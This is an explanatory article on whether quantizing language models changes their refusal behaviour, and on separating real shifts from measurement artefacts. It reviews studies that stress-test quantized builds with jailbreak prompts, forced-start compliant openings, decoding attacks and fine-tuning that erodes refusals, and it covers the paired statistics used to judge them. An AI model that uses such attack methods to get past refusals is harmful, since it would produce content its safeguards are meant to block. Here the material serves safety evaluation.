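# Telling real safety changes from measurement artefacts in quantized language models

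## What does quantization change, and what do safety tests of a quantized model measure?

Quantization means storing the numbers inside a neural network with fewer bits than its developer used. A language model consists mostly of weights, the billions of fixed numbers it multiplies its inputs by, and developers usually publish them at 16 bits each. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, takes up 14.96 GiB at that precision and 4.58 GiB in a common 4-bit version, according to the documentation of the *quantize* tool in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers.

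Safety tests usually cover the original 16-bit model, but many people run a quantized copy. Kaya (2026) points out in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that a third party has often made that copy with a single command. Studies contradict each other on whether the copy still declines the same requests. Nearly all of their evidence concerns quantization. It does not carry over to pruning, which deletes weights, or to distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, because those methods alter a model in other ways.

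### Rounding four weights

Four bits can encode sixteen different values. One list of sixteen values for a whole model would be hopelessly coarse, so quantizers divide the weights into small groups, often of 32 or 64, and give each group a scale of its own. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, write the basic rule for a group of weights at $b$ bits like this:

$$s = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{b-1}}, \qquad \hat{w} = s \cdot \mathrm{round}\left(\frac{w}{s}\right)$$

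Here $\hat{w}$ is the weight that the quantized model uses in place of $w$, and $s$ is the scale, which is also the distance between neighbouring values of $\hat{w}$. At 4 bits, the file stores one scale for the group and, for each weight, only the whole number $\mathrm{round}(w/s)$, which must lie between −8 and 7.

In an invented group of four weights, −0.80, 0.33, 0.14 and 0.04, the largest absolute value is 0.80, so the scale is 0.80/8 = 0.10. Dividing the weights by the scale gives −8, 3.3, 1.4 and 0.4, which round to −8, 3, 1 and 0. Multiplying these integers by the scale gives weights of −0.80, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.00, with rounding errors of 0, −0.03, −0.04 and −0.04. The table compares this result with three other ways of rounding the same group. Its last row gives the group's output when all four inputs equal 1, which is the sum of the weights.

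| Original | 4-bit, nearest value | 4-bit, error carried forward | MXFP4 with scale 1/8 | 8-bit, nearest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.75 | −0.80 |
| 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.33125 |
| 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.1375 |
| 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.0625 | 0.0375 |
| Sum: −0.29 | −0.40 | −0.30 | −0.1875 | −0.29375 |

Three of the four columns of rounded weights use about 4 bits per weight, but each changes the output differently. A weight's rounding error also depends on the neighbouring weights that share its scale. If the first weight were −1.60, the scale would double to 0.20, and 0.33 would round up to 0.40 instead of down to 0.30. So two 4-bit copies of one model made with different group sizes contain different errors.

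Going from 4 bits to 8 makes the quantization steps sixteen times finer. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) gives the usual approximation that each extra bit cuts the average squared error by a factor of about four, so four extra bits cut it by a factor of about 256. An 8-bit copy therefore makes a good null build, which is a copy altered so slightly that it shows how much test results move when the model has not meaningfully changed.

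### The formats

The size of a format is usually given in bits per weight, and the figure includes the scales. Kaya's main 4-bit format takes 4.50 bits per weight, because each group of 64 weights needs 32 extra bits for its scale and offset. Halving the group to 32 weights raises the figure to 5.00.

Plain round-to-nearest is the procedure in the second column of the table and nothing more. GPTQ, which Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) introduced in a paper of that name, rounds the weights in turn and adjusts those still waiting, so that each layer's output on some sample text stays close to the original's. The third column is a crude imitation. Rounding 0.33 down to 0.30 loses 0.03, so the next weight becomes 0.17 before its own rounding and ends at 0.20, further from its true value than necessary, yet the sum comes out almost right. (The real method spreads the correction over all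 the remaining weights, in proportions that depend on the inputs.)

AWQ, a method by Lin and colleagues, builds on the observation that the small share of weights that multiply the largest inputs matters far more than the rest. It scales these weights up before rounding and scales the inputs down to match, which reduces the weights' relative rounding error. On OPT-6.7B, an older open model, 3-bit round-to-nearest quantization raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from 10.86 to 23.54, while AWQ at the same bit width raised it only to 11.39.

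GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, and its builds have names such as Q8_0, Q6_K, Q4_K_M and Q2_K, where the digit gives the nominal number of bits per weight. According to llama.cpp's documentation, the actual averages for Llama-3.1-8B are higher, at 8.50, 6.56, 4.89 and 3.16 bits. Kurt describes the "K" formats as arranging weights in blocks of 256, splitting each block into smaller groups, and often quantizing the groups' scales too. A K build may also keep some parts of the model at more bits than others.

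MXFP4 is one of a family of formats defined in *Microscaling Data Formats for Deep Learning* (2023), in which a block of numbers shares one scale and each value is the scale times a small element. An MXFP4 block has 32 elements of 4 bits each and an 8-bit scale, so each weight takes 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits, as *Golden Ruler* (2026) computes. The scale has to be a power of two, and the values lie closer together near zero than at the extremes, which is why the fourth column of the table looks so different from the columns next to it. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models store weights in this format, as *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Inference* (2026) notes. However, the name doesn't always refer to this exact format, and *MXCode* (2026) applies "MXFP4" to three formats with two different block sizes.

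Some software quantizes the key-value cache, with or without quantizing the weights. The cache stores intermediate results for every earlier word of the conversation while the model writes, and rounding them saves memory.

Quantized copies of a model can share a format name but have different weights. In *Exploring the Trade-Offs*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) made 4-bit GPTQ copies of Llama-3.1-8B with two toolkits. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the original scored 76.65%, one copy 72.33% and the other 69.98%. Some of the gap between the copies may be due to chance, but their weights differ. A safety test therefore examines one build, which is a particular quantized copy made from a given checkpoint (the saved weights) with a given quantizer, settings and software version.

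### From a prompt to a refusal rate

Suppose a test set contains the request "Write an email that gets my neighbour to send me her bank password." The software first wraps the request in the chat template, which marks where the user's turn begins and ends. The build then produces a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In Kaya's tests, the build always chose the most probable next token, and the software cut the reply off after 128 tokens.

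Suppose a build's reply opens with "I cannot help you steal a password, but here is a friendly email that asks for it", and the email follows. A keyword detector would label this a refusal because it contains a listed phrase, "I cannot". A judge is a language model that reads the request and the whole reply, and a competent one would record that the build complied. A keyword detector can also miss a refusal that contains none of its listed phrases, such as "That would be fraud, and your neighbour could lose her savings".

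The refusal rate is the share of prompts that the model declines. The shift is the quantized build's refusal rate minus the original's on the same prompts. If the original declines 180 of 200 harmful requests and the build declines 170, the rates are 90% and 85%, and the shift is −5 percentage points. Many papers instead report the compliance rate, also called the attack success rate. This and the refusal rate add up to only roughly 100%, because some replies neither refuse nor comply. Kaya's judge, for example, had four labels: complying, partly complying, not complying and incoherent.

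Studies label replies in different ways. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, computed refusal rates from both text patterns and a judge, and flagged any build on which the two rates differed by 20 points or more. In one of Kaya's main tests, a forced start, the experimenter supplies the first words of a compliant reply and the model continues. Kaya could not use keywords to label these replies, because a keyword detector would look at the supplied words.

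Over-refusal means declining a harmless request, and measuring it requires separate prompts, such as "How do I kill a frozen program on my laptop?" It is common even before quantization. The three unquantized models in Kaya's study fully or partly refused between 17.2% and 26.0% of 250 safe requests from the XSTest test set. Kaya's rules count a partial answer against the model in both cases, as compliance if the request is harmful and as refusal if it is harmless. This is defensible, but a study with different rules could get different rates from the same replies.

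### Two meanings of calibration

Some studies test whether quantization worsens a model's calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence are correct. The confidence may be a number that the model states in words or a probability that the experimenter reads from its output. Calibration is different from accuracy, so a model that gets half its answers wrong is still perfectly calibrated if it gives every answer 50% confidence.

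In the quantization literature, "calibration data" means the sample text that GPTQ and AWQ need to choose their rounded values, which has nothing to do with confidence. Kaya's copies used 128 sequences of 512 tokens. Qwen's *llama.cpp* guide describes the equivalent step for GGUF files, which uses a "calibration" text to estimate which weights matter most. "Tuning text" is a safer name, since the text is used to steer the rounding. Kadadekar's paper uses "calibrated" in another sense, for a screening score whose cut-offs come from the study's own data.

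### Real changes and artefacts

A real change is a difference in behaviour that the quantized weights cause across the population of prompts one cares about. An artefact is a reported change that the measurement or set-up caused, rather than the quantized weights.

Defining a safety change "over the population" excludes changes to individual replies that cancel out. In Kaya's forced-start test, an 8-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B reproduced 35% of the original's replies token for token. The software was deterministic, so rounding caused the other replies to differ. But if one prompt flips from refusal to compliance while another flips the other way, a user's overall risk stays the same. Someone who cares about one specific request may see it differently, and for that person the relevant population is the many ways of phrasing that request.

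A reported difference between a build and its original can have six sources other than a real change:

- Another sample of prompts would have given another figure. On 200 jailbreak prompts (requests written to get around refusal), Kaya's 4-bit build of Qwen3-4B complied 10.0 points more often than the original. On 400 fresh prompts of the same kind the shift was 3.8 points, and it was not significant after correction for multiple tests.
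- Labels are unstable under tiny disturbances. The 8-bit Llama build just mentioned changed the label on 10.1% of prompts, while its overall rate moved by only 1.2 points, with an interval that includes zero.
- Detectors and judges make mistakes. Kaya's judge found harmful content in 21.1% of Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start replies, and Kaya's own reading found it in 38.3%. An error of that size matters most when it falls unevenly on the original and the build.
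- A score may sit so close to its maximum or minimum that it can hardly move. Without a forced start, the original Qwen3-4B complied with 0.4% of 562 harmful requests, so no build of it could have shown a fall of more than 0.4 points. Ceilings and floors mostly hide changes, but they can also make one model look immune beside another that had more room to move.
- The usual measures of calibration error are biased. They sort answers into groups by confidence and look for gaps between confidence and accuracy, and with few answers in a group, chance alone opens a gap. Even a perfectly calibrated build then gets an error above zero, and the excess can differ between a build and its original.
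- The set-up may have changed along with the weights. Llama's chat template inserts the current date, so Kaya fixed the date to keep runs on different days comparable. Kaya also compared the llama.cpp builds with a 16-bit copy running in llama.cpp, and not with the one running in MLX, the Apple library behind the other builds.

Unlike the other artefacts, a changed set-up can have a real effect on the user. Someone who downloads a GGUF file with a faulty chat template gets a model that really does refuse less, or more. But rounding does not cause this change, so a different bit width would not fix it.

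## What have studies of quantized models reported, and where do they contradict each other?

People who quantize a model usually check that the copy still writes well and answers questions correctly, but they assume its refusals haven't changed. Two studies from 2024 looked at what such checks might miss. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues) studied compressed models, and *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites it as an examination of how two quantization methods can degrade safety. According to Kadadekar's summary, *Beyond Perplexity* (Zhichao Xu and colleagues) argued that perplexity is a poor guide to the safety of a compressed model.

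A year later, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared 66 quantized variants. Kaya reports that they labelled replies with a judge they had checked against human labels, and that no quantization method was consistently the safest. Later studies have made larger claims, but the overall findings are no simpler.

### Training mixed in with rounding

Chen and colleagues concluded more bluntly that every quantization technique they tried made models less safe. They made 4-bit and 8-bit copies of two older chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct, and measured attack success on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. They report that the attack success rate was 0.3% for the original Llama and 42.4% for its 4-bit AWQ copy. For Gemma, the corresponding rates were 9.2% and 17.9%. Their larger aim was a repair method that retrains a small part of the quantized weights to restore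 refusals.

Most of the jump from 0.3% to 42.4% probably has nothing to do with quantization. Chen and colleagues scored the AWQ copies under a decoding attack, which changes how the model picks its next token, for instance by raising the temperature (the setting that controls how often it picks a less probable token). They report that Llama's rate rose from 29.8% to 42.4% at a temperature of 0.95. If 29.8% is the original's rate under the same attack, as the wording suggests, then the attack accounts for 29.5 points of the jump and quantization for 12.6. The 8-bit AWQ copy scored 39.1%, so 9.3 of those 12.6 points appeared at a precision where rounding should hardly matter.

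The other three methods, AQLM, LLM-QAT and QLoRA, involve further training. Chen and colleagues supplied ten training examples of one kind at a time: harmless conversations, innocuous-looking instructions with answers meant to make the model more compliant, or harmful requests with harmful answers. After training on the harmless conversations, the 4-bit Llama copies had attack success rates of 18.5% (AQLM), 16.9% (LLM-QAT) and 42.3% (QLoRA). After training on the harmful requests and answers, the rates were 77.4%, 71.2% and 85.3%.

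These copies differ from the original in training as well as rounding, and the 8-bit results suggest that the training caused most of the damage. With the harmless conversations, the 8-bit copies scored 17.1%, 15.1% and 41.7%, each within two points of its 4-bit counterpart. Chen and colleagues also cite earlier work in which slight fine-tuning weakened the safety of unquantized models. Their results are therefore weak evidence about plain 4-bit rounding, though they are a good reason to choose training examples carefully.

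### Good text, fewer refusals

In June 2026, Kadadekar concluded that a developer cannot skip safety tests on a quantized copy even if its text quality has held up. The figures supporting this conclusion are among the largest in this literature.

The study covers six models: Llama-3.2 1B and 3B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B, phi-2 and Mistral-7B. Kadadekar tested each at up to seven GGUF levels, from 16 bits down to Q2_K, and added five AWQ and six GPTQ copies. That makes 51 combinations of model and format, six of which serve as the originals. The figures match those in Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), which describes the runs in more detail but was not peer reviewed. According to that report, the "original" for each of the two 7B models was itself an 8-bit copy.

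Each combination was tested on 735 quality prompts, which cover tasks such as summarizing and writing code, and 468 safety prompts. Only 220 of the safety prompts measure refusal, and Banterhearts lists these as 100 direct requests from AdvBench and 120 jailbreak prompts. The other 248 test truthfulness and social bias. The main quality measure was BERTScore, which compares the meaning of a model's text with that of a reference text.

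Kadadekar calls a build a "hidden danger" if its quality stays within 2 points of the original's, or improves, while its refusal rate falls by at least 10 points. Nine builds met this definition. A tenth, the Q2_K build of Mistral-7B, missed it because its BERTScore fell by 2.12 points. Across the ten, refusal rates fell by 11 to 68 points. The largest drop was in the GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B, whose refusal rate went from 93.6% to 25.5% while its BERTScore rose by 8.5 points.

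Of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds in the study, seven were among the nine hidden dangers. The other four also lost refusals, by 14 to 48 points in Banterhearts' figures. They were not labelled hidden dangers only because their text quality fell too, so an ordinary quality check would have flagged them.

GGUF builds of similar size did far better. By the judge's labels, refusal rates changed by at most 2.73 points in the six Q4_K_M builds, but by up to 56.8 points in AWQ builds and 51.4 in GPTQ builds. (The falls of 11 to 68 points come from text patterns, and the judge found smaller falls for several builds.) Even Q3_K_S, which uses fewer bits per weight than AWQ or GPTQ, produced only one hidden danger, a fall of 13.6 points in Llama-3.2-1B. A shortage of bits therefore does not explain the problems with the AWQ and GPTQ builds.

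Kadadekar also correlated quality with safety within each model, across its quantized versions. For all 36 pairs of a quality measure and a safety measure, the correlation was positive in some models and negative in others. Mixed signs are likely even if quality and safety are unrelated, because the correlations in all six models would then have the same sign only one time in 32. The mixed signs are good evidence against using quality as a stand-in for safety, but weak evidence that the relationship between the two really runs in opposite directions in different models. Kadadekar accordingly treats the correlations as a rough screen and relies mainly on the ten builds.

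According to Banterhearts, the text of some builds improved because a model that has stopped refusing writes long, fluent answers to harmful requests, and quality measures reward these. But Kadadekar lists the quality tasks separately from the safety tasks, and they are things like summarizing and answering questions. Complying with harmful requests could not raise a score on those. Rounding the weights has no obvious way of improving a summary either, so neither document accounts for the 8-point gain.

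Kadadekar built a less resource-intensive warning score from changes in how refusals begin and how long they are. At the chosen cut-off, the score flagged all ten builds and classed 23 of the 45 quantized builds as low-risk. However, Kadadekar fitted the score to those same 45 builds and says it needs refitting before use with other software.

The practical advice applies whatever caused the drops in refusals. If a developer's AWQ copy refuses far less than the original, a quality check that misses this is inadequate, whether the cause is the rounding or something else in how the copy runs. The claim that the AWQ and GPTQ methods themselves caused the drops is much stronger. Banterhearts makes that claim explicitly and advises never using either method in safety-critical applications.

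### Mostly harmless AWQ

In the same month, Prasad and Pal (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*. They tested nine chat models from six families in three versions (16-bit, 8-bit GPTQ and 4-bit AWQ) and at six temperatures from 0 to 1. They report results for 161 of the 162 combinations, with about 2,000 replies per combination and 322,000 in total. A panel of six judge models labelled the replies.

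In seven of the nine models, the 4-bit copy had the same attack success rate as the original or a lower one. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, where the rate nearly doubled, from 18.5% to 36.0%. Prasad and Pal call standard quantization "usually safety-neutral" and see a larger risk in high temperatures, which make a model's decisions less stable. When they tested quantization and temperature together, the combined effect was mostly smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

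Kadadekar and Prasad and Pal both tested the 4-bit format AWQ. All five of Kadadekar's AWQ builds refused less often, by about 14 to 62 points, while at most two of Prasad and Pal's nine became easier to attack. The choice of models might explain the difference, since the AWQ copy of SmolLM3-3B was much worse than the original. But it is unlikely that, by chance, one study would include only fragile models and the other mostly robust ones.

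Prasad and Pal suggest that a model's fragility depends on how safe it was before quantization, since SmolLM3-3B started with the weakest safety of the nine models. Kadadekar's figures don't fit this well. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B started with almost the same refusal rate, 93.6% and 93.2% as measured by text patterns. Under AWQ, the Llama model's rate fell by 62 percentage points and the Qwen model's by 14.

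### Rounding the cache

In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou studied how quantizing the key-value cache affects refusals. They tested eleven models, from 3.8B to 72B parameters, on 1,894 prompts. With a low-bit cache, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, although its perplexity rose by only 3%.

That 15.2% is a share of the refusals, not a drop in percentage points. If a model had refused 90% of the prompts, then lost 15.2% of those refusals and gained none elsewhere, its refusal rate would have dropped by 13.7 points. The cache result looks slightly larger than it is when compared with Kadadekar's falls without this conversion.

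The bit width at which refusals collapsed differed by four bits between model families, so Xu and colleagues conclude that no bit width is safe for every model. On their "conditional flip" measure, 30.3% of Qwen2.5-7B's decisions flipped even with a standard 8-bit cache format in vLLM, a popular program for serving models. That is roughly 150 times the rate for a simulated 8-bit cache with evenly spaced values.

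The format, fp8_e5m2, uses most of its bits to cover a huge range of sizes. It has only four values between one power of two and the next, such as 1, 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75, so it rounds large entries coarsely. An 8-bit copy can therefore serve as a null build only if its rounding steps are small. The 8-bit weights in other studies seem to meet this condition. Kadadekar's four Q8_0 builds moved by at most 2.6 points on the judge's labels, and none of Kaya's 8-bit builds showed a significant shift after correction for multiple tests.

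Xu and colleagues also offer a remedy. They use a 20-prompt diagnostic to sort models by how their refusals fail, then adjust the cache, which recovers up to 97% of what the model had lost. The whole procedure takes about 35 minutes on a GPU.

### The studies side by side

| Study | Builds | Test | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kharinaev and colleagues | 66 quantized variants | Judge, checked against human labels | No method consistently safest |
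| Chen and colleagues | AWQ, AQLM, LLM-QAT and QLoRA copies of two 7B models, at 4 and 8 bits | Attack success on AdvBench, with a decoding attack for AWQ | Higher attack success in every copy |
| Kadadekar | 34 GGUF, 5 AWQ and 6 GPTQ builds of six models up to 7B | 220 harmful and jailbreak prompts, labelled by text patterns and a judge | Refusal down 11 to 68 points in ten builds whose text quality held or nearly held; at most 2.7 points of change at Q4_K_M by the judge |
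| Prasad and Pal | 8-bit GPTQ and 4-bit AWQ copies of nine models | About 2,000 replies per combination, labelled by six judges | 4-bit attack success unchanged or lower in seven models; SmolLM3-3B up from 18.5% to 36.0% |
| Xu and colleagues | Low-bit caches in eleven models, 3.8B to 72B | 1,894 prompts | Mistral-7B loses 15.2% of its refusals; no bit width safe for all models |
| Kaya | MLX and llama.cpp builds of three models, 3B to 4B | 562 requests with a forced start and 400 jailbreak prompts, labelled by a judge and partly by hand | Default 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B complies more after a forced start; that of Llama-3.2-3B complies less with jailbreaks |

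Much of this disagreement may not be real. Two studies of AWQ can both be right if they tested different models, and the measures in the table also differ. A true contradiction would require two studies that applied the same quantization method to the same model and got different results.

### Llama-3.2-3B, twice

Kadadekar and Kaya each quantized Llama-3.2-3B with AWQ and GPTQ. In Kadadekar's tests, refusal fell by 22.7 points with AWQ and by 20.9 with GPTQ. In Kaya's, compliance with jailbreak prompts fell by a statistically significant 5.2 points with GPTQ and rose by 1.0 point with AWQ, which was not significant. The two studies therefore disagree about whether GPTQ made the model more or less permissive, and about how much AWQ changed it.

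An unlucky draw of prompts from the same pool is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Kaya's 95% interval for the AWQ shift, which allows for such luck, runs from −3.0 to +4.8 points, while Banterhearts puts the AWQ copy's refusal rate between 47.3% and 60.0%, well below the original's 76.4%. The two studies do agree in part about this model. Kaya's tests showed no significant shift in the Q4_K_M build, and Banterhearts' judge found that both the original and the Q4_K_M build refused every prompt.

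Here is what differed between the two experiments. The details in the middle column come mostly from Banterhearts.

| | Kadadekar | Kaya |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 100 direct harmful requests and 120 jailbreaks | 400 jailbreaks from the WildJailbreak set |
| Original model's score | Refuses 76.4% by text patterns, 100% by the judge | Complies with 45.0% |
| Quantizer software | AutoAWQ and AutoGPTQ, groups of 128 weights | mlx-lm, groups of 64 weights |
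| Program running the original | Ollama | MLX |
| Program running the AWQ and GPTQ copies | Transformers | MLX |
| Labels | Text patterns, with language models as judges | Qwen2.5-14B as judge |
| Longest reply | 256 tokens | 128 tokens |
| Shift with AWQ | Refusal −22.7 points | Compliance +1.0 point |
| Shift with GPTQ | Refusal −20.9 points | Compliance −5.2 points |

The choice of prompts could matter a good deal. Kaya's default 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B complied 10.3 points less often than the original on the 400 jailbreak prompts, but showed no shift on 562 plainer harmful requests with a forced start. Since the same researcher got such different results from the same build, a prompt set that is nearly half direct requests may well produce different results from one made up entirely of jailbreaks.

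The quantized weights also differed, because the two studies used different software and group sizes. Banterhearts used the default settings of AutoAWQ and AutoGPTQ, and Kaya used mlx-lm's default tuning text.

Text patterns and the judge give almost the same falls for this model in Kadadekar's study (22.7 points each for AWQ, 20.9 and 21.8 for GPTQ). However, Banterhearts' account of its runs implies that Qwen2.5-7B judged the original Llama's replies, while Gemma 3 12B judged those of the AWQ and GPTQ copies. Kadadekar later had a third model, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 items from across the study, and all ten of the suspect builds kept their classification.

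The two studies also differ in the software they used to run the models. Kaya ran the original and its AWQ and GPTQ copies in MLX with the same chat template. Banterhearts ran the original in Ollama, which is built on llama.cpp, but ran the AWQ and GPTQ copies in Transformers, a Python library from Hugging Face. The GGUF builds, including the Q4_K_M builds whose results hardly changed, also ran in Ollama.

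## How many prompts does it take to show that a refusal rate has changed?

Before looking for the cause of a shift in refusal rate, one has to rule out chance in the choice of prompts. The number of prompts needed depends on the size of the shift and on how many labels change between the original model and the quantized build. Roughly, a few hundred prompts are enough to detect a shift of 5 to 10 percentage points, while a shift of 2 points takes a few thousand.

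### Separate prompts for each model

Score each reply 1 if the model complied and 0 if it did not. If the model complies with a share $p$ of all such prompts, one score has a variance of $p(1-p)$, and the average over $n$ independent prompts has a variance of $p(1-p)/n$. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one. When models A and B answer separate sets of prompts, luck affects each rate independently, so the variances add up:

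$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n_A} + \frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n_B}}$$

In Kaya's forced-start test, the original Qwen2.5-3B complied with 101 of 562 requests (18.0%) and its default 4-bit build with 136 (24.2%), according to the judge. The shift is +6.2 points, and the formula gives a standard error of 2.4 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so it would run from 1.5 to 11.0 points.

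### The same prompts for both models

That interval is too wide, because both models answered the same 562 requests. Some requests are easier to refuse than others, and much of this variation is common to both models. Subtracting the scores prompt by prompt cancels out the shared variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the gain in precision "free", since it requires no extra prompts.

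Kaya's figures give this breakdown of the 562 requests:

| | Build complied | Build did not comply |
|---|---|---|
| Original complied | 68 | 33 |
| Original did not comply | 68 | 393 |

Let $b$ be the number of prompts on which only the original complied (33) and $c$ the number on which only the build did (68). Subtracting the original's score from the build's gives −1 for the first group, +1 for the second and 0 for the other 461 prompts. The average difference is $(c-b)/n$, which is the shift. The average squared difference is $(b+c)/n$, because the square is 1 wherever the label changed. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, and dividing it by $n$ and taking the root gives the standard error:

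$$\text{shift} = \frac{c-b}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{\sqrt{b+c-(c-b)^2/n}}{n}$$

For Qwen2.5-3B, the shift is 35/562, or 6.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.8 points, so the interval runs from 2.8 to 9.7 points. If each model were tested on separate prompts, an interval this narrow would require about 1,060 prompts per model.

The gain from pairing is often larger. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an optimized model that answers about half of the questions correctly and differs from the original on about 10% of them. Ignoring the pairing in that case makes the standard error about 2.2 times too large, so a real loss in accuracy can be mistaken for noise.

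### McNemar's exact test

A test published by the statistician Quinn McNemar in 1947 uses only the prompts whose label changed. If the build's true rate equals the original's, a changed label is equally likely to have gone either way, like a tossed coin. The exact version of the test asks how often $b+c$ tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed labels:

$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

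If $b$ and $c$ are equal, $p$ is 1. For 101 tosses split 33 to 68, $p$ is about 0.0006. By convention, researchers call a result significant if $p$ is below 0.05. Five changed labels can't reach that level, since even five in the same direction give a $p$ of 0.0625.

Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided version, which detects only degradation and is more sensitive to it. A two-sided test suits refusals better because Kaya found significant shifts in both directions.

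The 461 prompts with unchanged labels don't enter the formula. Kübler and colleagues therefore recommend leaving out test items that are unlikely to flip. They cut MMLU Pro, a set of exam-style questions, almost in half while keeping most of the questions that flipped. A safety tester could likewise drop requests that every build refuses, but the shift measured on the trimmed set would no longer apply to the full set. On the 101 changed prompts alone, for example, Qwen2.5-3B's shift would be 35 points.

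### From 562 prompts to 100

If Kaya had used 100 prompts and found the same proportions, the shift would still be +6.2 points, but the interval would run from about −2 to +14. Rounded to whole prompts, about 18 labels would have changed, 6 in one direction and 12 in the other. That gives $p$ = 0.24, so Kaya could not have shown that the refusal rate had changed, even though the build's behaviour was the same.

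Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, adapt a classical formula for planning such comparisons. If $r$ is the share of prompts whose label changes and $\delta$ is the true shift, both as fractions, this many prompts will give a significant result at least 80% of the time:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\, r}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{7.85\, r}{\delta^2}$$

For Qwen2.5-3B, with 18% of labels changing and a shift of 6.2 points, the formula gives about 360 prompts. With 100 prompts, a tester would detect the shift less than one time in three. The table gives results for other shifts. Its two columns cover most of the likely range of label changes, since the default 4-bit builds in Kaya's forced-start test changed between 8.0% and 18.5% of labels.

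| True shift | Prompts needed if 10% of labels change | Prompts needed if 20% of labels change |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 80 | 160 |
| 5 points | 310 | 630 |
| 3 points | 870 | 1,740 |
| 2 points | 1,960 | 3,920 |

Miller starts from different assumptions and gets a similar figure, 969 questions to detect a difference of 3 points. Zhuang and colleagues rearrange the formula to find the smallest shift that a given test can reliably detect. If 10% of answers change, that shift is 8.9 points with 100 questions and 4.0 with 500. They compared four models with their 4-bit copies on four benchmarks, using 500 questions each, and the largest of the sixteen differences was 3.2 points. This is below 4.0, so the comparisons neither establish small losses nor rule them out. A paired test might have settled some of the comparisons, but Zhuang and colleagues hadn't kept the results for individual questions.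 They advise others to publish $b$ and $c$.

One check in Kaya's study happens to show the danger of stopping early. Kaya added the rounding error of the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B to the original model's weights and stored the sum at 16 bits. This copy should behave almost exactly like the 4-bit build. On the first 150 prompts, the copy shifted by only +0.7 points, compared with +4.7 for the 4-bit build. On all 562 prompts, the shifts were +4.8 and +6.2.

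Collecting several replies to each prompt averages out the randomness in a model's replies but not the luck in the choice of prompts, so it can't replace adding more prompts. In an example of Miller's, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, asking each question twice cuts the variance of a model's score by a third, and no number of repetitions can cut it by more than two thirds.

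### Small test sets

Intervals of 1.96 standard errors rely on a normal approximation, justified by the central limit theorem (CLT), that works badly for small samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with known true rates. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. That share fell further with fewer questions, and paired comparisons had the same problem.

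The approximation fails completely for a model that refuses everything. If the model complies with none of 50 harmful requests, the estimated standard error is zero, and the interval for its compliance rate contains only 0%. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 0% to 7.1%.

Bootstrap intervals don't solve this. They are made by repeatedly drawing prompts at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and measuring how much the shift varies. Kaya's intervals use 10,000 such draws. For Qwen2.5-3B, the interval of 2.8 to 9.8 almost matches the formula's. But without a forced start, only one of Qwen3-4B's 562 labels changed at 4 bits, and it changed towards compliance. The bootstrap interval runs from 0.0 to +0.5 points. It cannot extend below zero because redrawing the same prompts cannot produce a change in the other direction. The exact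 test gives $p$ = 1.00 for the same data.

### Many comparisons

A study of quantization usually tests several models in several formats. If none of the builds has really changed and the tests are independent, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 26% with six tests and 90% with 45, the number of quantized builds in Kadadekar's study.

Holm's correction keeps the chance of any false alarm in a family of tests at or below 5%. One sorts the p-values and multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one less, and so on down to one. No corrected value may be smaller than the one before it or larger than 1. Here is the procedure applied to Kaya's six comparisons on the safe requests from XSTest:

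| Build | Shift in refusals | $p$ | Multiplied by | Corrected $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, default 4-bit | −6.4 | 0.014 | 6 | 0.083 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MXFP4 | +6.0 | 0.040 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-4B, MXFP4 | +4.8 | 0.081 | 4 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MXFP4 | +1.2 | 0.73 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-4B, default 4-bit | +1.2 | 0.75 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, default 4-bit | −0.4 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |

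(The first product is slightly off because the p-value is rounded.) The intervals for the first two builds exclude zero, so either result would have looked like a finding if reported alone. Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start shift is still clearly significant after the correction, at 0.0019.

Leaderboards have the same problem. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, ranked six open models on 1,497 questions and concluded that claims about their order hold up only if the analysis accounts for pairing and multiple comparisons.

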